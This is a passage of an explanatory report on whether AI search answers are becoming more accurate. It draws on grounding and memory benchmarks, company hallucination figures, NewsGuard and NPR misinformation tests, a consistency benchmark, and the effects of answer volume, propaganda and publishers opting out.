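| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 51.5% | 45.6% |
| o3 | 74.8% | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 55.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 30.6% | 62.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro did about 20 points better than its predecessor on search and 13 points better on memory, but 5 points worse on grounding. All three differences are larger than the test's margins of error. Oumi found a similar pattern when AI Overviews moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, with fewer wrong answers but also fewer fully supported ones.

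One possible reason is that a model that remembers more can add more from memory. *ClashEval* found that models were less likely to follow a document when they were confident in their own answer. Gemini 3 Pro may therefore have lost some of its grounding points for true statements that the document did not contain. Such statements do less harm than false ones, but a reader can't tell the two apart by checking the source.

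Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had mixed results. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, by about 10 points on search but trailed it by 9 on grounding. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, did far better than either on grounding, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less faithful to its sources.

Newer versions can also be worse. GPT-5.1 scored 15 points below GPT-5 on search and almost 20 points below it on grounding. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2, recovered, and by March 2026 it led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter on AI benchmarks. Progress was slower on search and memory. The newsletter's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both, with 85.56% and 78.93%, but only about two points above Gemini 3 Pro on each.

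These scores are not error rates for ordinary questions, because the researchers picked memory questions that other models had found difficult and because an accuracy score does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. Claude 4.5 Opus's 30.6% on memory could mean that it was often wrong, which would be a serious fault, or that it often declined to guess, which could be a strength in a product that can search.

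### What companies report

The companies' own tests mostly show fewer hallucinations in newer models. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites OpenAI's average hallucination rates for the reasoning versions of three successive models: 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in OpenAI's test but did worse in Google's. The two companies used different questions and may have run the models with different settings, so both results could be right.

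Claimer's *Public evidence library* reports a larger improvement from OpenAI's internal tests. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. In conversations where users had flagged a factual error, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. These percentages don't show how many errors remain, because a fall from 20 errors per hundred answers to 9.5 and a fall from 2 to 0.95 are both reductions of 52.5%. A model can also make fewer false claims by writing shorter answers.

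The settings behind a published score may differ from those that users get. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's blog post carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much computation the model may use for reasoning. A search feature that has to answer within seconds may not have time for the effort that produced the best score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers, also told Fortune that the technical document for GPT-6 Astra did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations.

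Abstaining less often can cancel out a model's gain in knowledge by adding wrong answers. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, leaving its net score slightly lower. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Models with search tools answer almost all of those questions correctly, so search can fill most of the gaps in a model's knowledge of short, settled facts.

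### False news claims since 2024

News is a harder test because a false story can spread before anyone publishes a correction. NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and records whether they repeat each claim, debunk it or give no real response. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares NewsGuard's results from August 2024 and August 2025. The table adds two other rounds of testing.

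| Round | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not published | Not published |

The headline about false information doubling is accurate but leaves out non-responses, which NewsGuard also counts as failures. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that the failure rate including non-responses fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots both debunked and repeated more false claims because they had stopped declining to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to companies letting chatbots respond to more prompts and giving them web access.

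The questions that chatbots used to decline seem to have been the difficult ones. In 2024, out of every 100 prompts, they declined 31 and were right on 51 of the 69 they answered, or 74%. In the later round they declined none, and gave 14 more debunkings and 17 more false answers. If they handled the other 69 prompts as before, they would have been right on only 14 of the 31 new answers, or 45%. This is a rough calculation because NewsGuard used different false claims in each round.

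The chatbots did clearly better in 2025 than in 2024 if false answers carry no penalty. But if each false answer cancels out one correct answer, the two years are nearly equal, with scores of 51 − 18 = 33 in 2024 and 65 − 35 = 30 in 2025.

The averages also hide large differences between products. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false answers rose from zero in 2024 to 46% in August 2025, while the rate for Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37%. Claude had the lowest rate in 2025, at 10%, followed by Gemini at 17%. These products all had access to much the same web, so their makers' choices must strongly affect how often they give false answers.

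The size of the increase since August 2024 also depends on which month of 2025 is used. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 20%, barely higher than in August 2024. The rate then rose 15 points in a month, far too fast for a gradual trend in model quality to explain. One possible cause is that August's false claims were harder to check. The broader failure rate also varied from month to month, falling from 40% in June to 25% in July.

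In 2026 there is no sign of a further large rise. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims in January and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard ran another round in May, but its public summary gives no percentage.

In July, NPR asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025. Half of the questions were neutral, and the rest assumed that the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

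The AI summaries on search pages did worse than the chatbots, although they still debunked most of the stories. Google's overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story, while Bing's summaries appeared for under half and usually did not. NPR also checked the ordinary search results, counting them as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Ordinary results failed more often than chatbots but less often than AI summaries. Google objected that such searches are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

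The success rate of three-quarters in July 2026 matches NewsGuard's figure for July 2025, although the two tests used different chatbots, claims and rules. The models may still have improved in that time. Each test uses recent falsehoods, so even a much better model has to answer before fact-checkers have written much about them.

### Better answers and more wrong ones

A product can become more accurate and still produce more wrong answers, because the total also depends on how many questions it answers:

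wrong answers = questions asked × share answered × error rate

Suppose a search engine receives a billion questions a month. An improved model halves the error rate of its AI answers, and the company becomes confident enough to show them on three times as many searches.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 20% | 60% |
| AI answers | 200 million | 600 million |
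| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 20 million | 30 million |
| Right answers | 180 million | 570 million |

The company's claim that it had halved its error rate and a critic's report of 50% more errors would both be true. Whether users are better off also depends on what would have happened in the 400 million searches that now get an AI answer. Without one, the people who made those searches would have read the ordinary results, and some of them would have formed a false belief.

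The new model adds 10 million wrong answers. The change reduces the total number of misled users if more than 10 million of those 400 million searches (2.5%) would have misled the user anyway, and increases it if fewer would have. NPR's comparison suggests that either outcome is possible, since chatbots failed less often than ordinary results on the same false stories and AI summaries failed more often.

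AI Mode reached a billion monthly users in about a year, so its error rate would have to fall very quickly to keep the number of wrong answers from rising.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests whether models can be right every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with small changes in names, order or layout.

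Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these results, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. With six correct answers, the result is 15/15 = 1. With five, it falls to 5/15, or one-third. The score for a group is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in a group is therefore 96% accurate on a single try but scores only 33% for consistency.

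The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on one try and averaged 85.8% for consistency. The table includes three models that Google has used in AI Mode (Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen).

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
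| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that sometimes gets a question wrong is less likely to get it right 16 times in a row than once. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its consistency score would have been about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. It had a 2.2% chance of failing one try at a question and a 2.1% chance of failing four in a row.

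Repeating a question would therefore expose few of the best model's mistakes. For Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode, the equivalent figures were 7.5% and 4.4%, so more of its errors appeared only some of the time. Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, and says this usually produces a better one. That might help with an intermittent mistake, but less with one the model makes every time.

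These percentages are not error rates for search, because the models had no search tools and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Problems with visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, caused 73% of the wrong answers. On groups without pictures, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% for consistency. People answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, but nobody tested whether a person could get 16 in a row.

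Even a small error rate affects many people when a product answers billions of questions. If an answer feature were right 98% of the time, a billion answers would include 20 million wrong ones. Someone who asked it 10 questions a day for a week would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98⁷⁰), assuming independent errors. But a user whose first few dozen answers were all correct could easily conclude that the feature was always reliable.

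### Whether some errors are unavoidable

Kelly and colleagues also found reasons for optimism. Most of the models solved at least one question in every group on some try, so they rarely lacked the basic ability. The researchers expect standards to rise until people count on models to do reliably what is now at the limit of the models' abilities. Recent gains in the consistency score support this expectation. It rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. Together with the gains from search, this is the best argument that errors will become less common as models improve.

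In its summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or ability to search and reason, because some questions have no answer. But it says hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain instead of giving a false answer.

According to the summary, a smaller model can also sometimes recognize its limits more easily. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A more capable model might therefore give wrong answers where a less capable one would have declined, as seems to have happened with the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests.

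Abstention solves the problem only if the model can recognize when it should abstain, and sometimes it has no sign that anything is wrong. If every available page gives the same wrong opening year for a museum, a careful model will repeat it confidently, as would a careful person. Some false answers therefore seem unavoidable for any system that relies on what people have published. Their rate could still be far lower than today's, but this argument doesn't establish how low.

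Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objects that the errors are unpredictable. In a post that Webb reproduces, written after Oumi's results appeared, he compared searching with AI to driving a car that veers off unpredictably a tenth of the time. The comparison exaggerates the harm, since most wrong answers do much less harm than a crash. But the unpredictability does matter, because high average accuracy is little help to someone who cannot tell which answers to distrust.

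People may also stop looking for errors as errors become rarer. If checking an answer takes two minutes, a reader who checks every one will find a mistake about every 20 minutes when 10% are wrong, but only about every 100 minutes when 2% are wrong, and many people would reasonably give up. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks, where a high score on one try can hide a model's inconsistency.

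This is a good argument for not relying on readers to catch mistakes, but it does not show that better models leave readers worse off. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and readers go from catching half of the errors to catching none. The share of answers that mislead them falls from 5% to 2%. It would rise only if they had previously caught more than 80% of the errors, which seems unlikely, since so few people open the links. The greater danger is that people will trust a more accurate product with more serious decisions, so each remaining error does more damage.

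### Pressures from outside the model

The web that these models search also contains a growing share of AI-written pages. Better models should write more accurate pages, but an article that a weak model wrote in 2024 stays online until someone corrects or removes it, and its mistakes can still mislead a strong model in 2026.

Better models also help people who want to deceive. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles as propagandists have adopted generative AI. A company can train its model to distrust such pages, but propagandists can use capable models to rewrite the same story in many styles. In NPR's test, AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled the model, or a shortage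 of better sources may have caused both the citations and the failures.

Publishers can make that shortage worse by withdrawing their pages. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced a UK test of a setting that lets a site keep its content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google says that opting out won't affect a site's ranking in ordinary results, so publishers lose less by leaving. They still have a reason to stay, because a site that opts out gets no visitors from the AI features.

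The best sources may be the first to leave answer features. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than sites with misinformation to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. If publishers use the new setting in the same way, answer features could lose careful reporting and keep the propaganda. A better model might detect the weaker evidence and abstain more often, but it could not replace the missing reporting.

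Finally, a search company's most capable model may not write the answer. Search companies must answer a huge number of questions quickly and cheaply, which favors smaller models and less reasoning. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score dropped from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model built for speed, scored 44.7% at high effort and 8.0% at its minimum setting. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored no lower at low effort, so speed does not always reduce reliability. But Google began using Hydrogen only for the hardest AI Overview questions, so a person with an easy question may get an answer from a weaker model.
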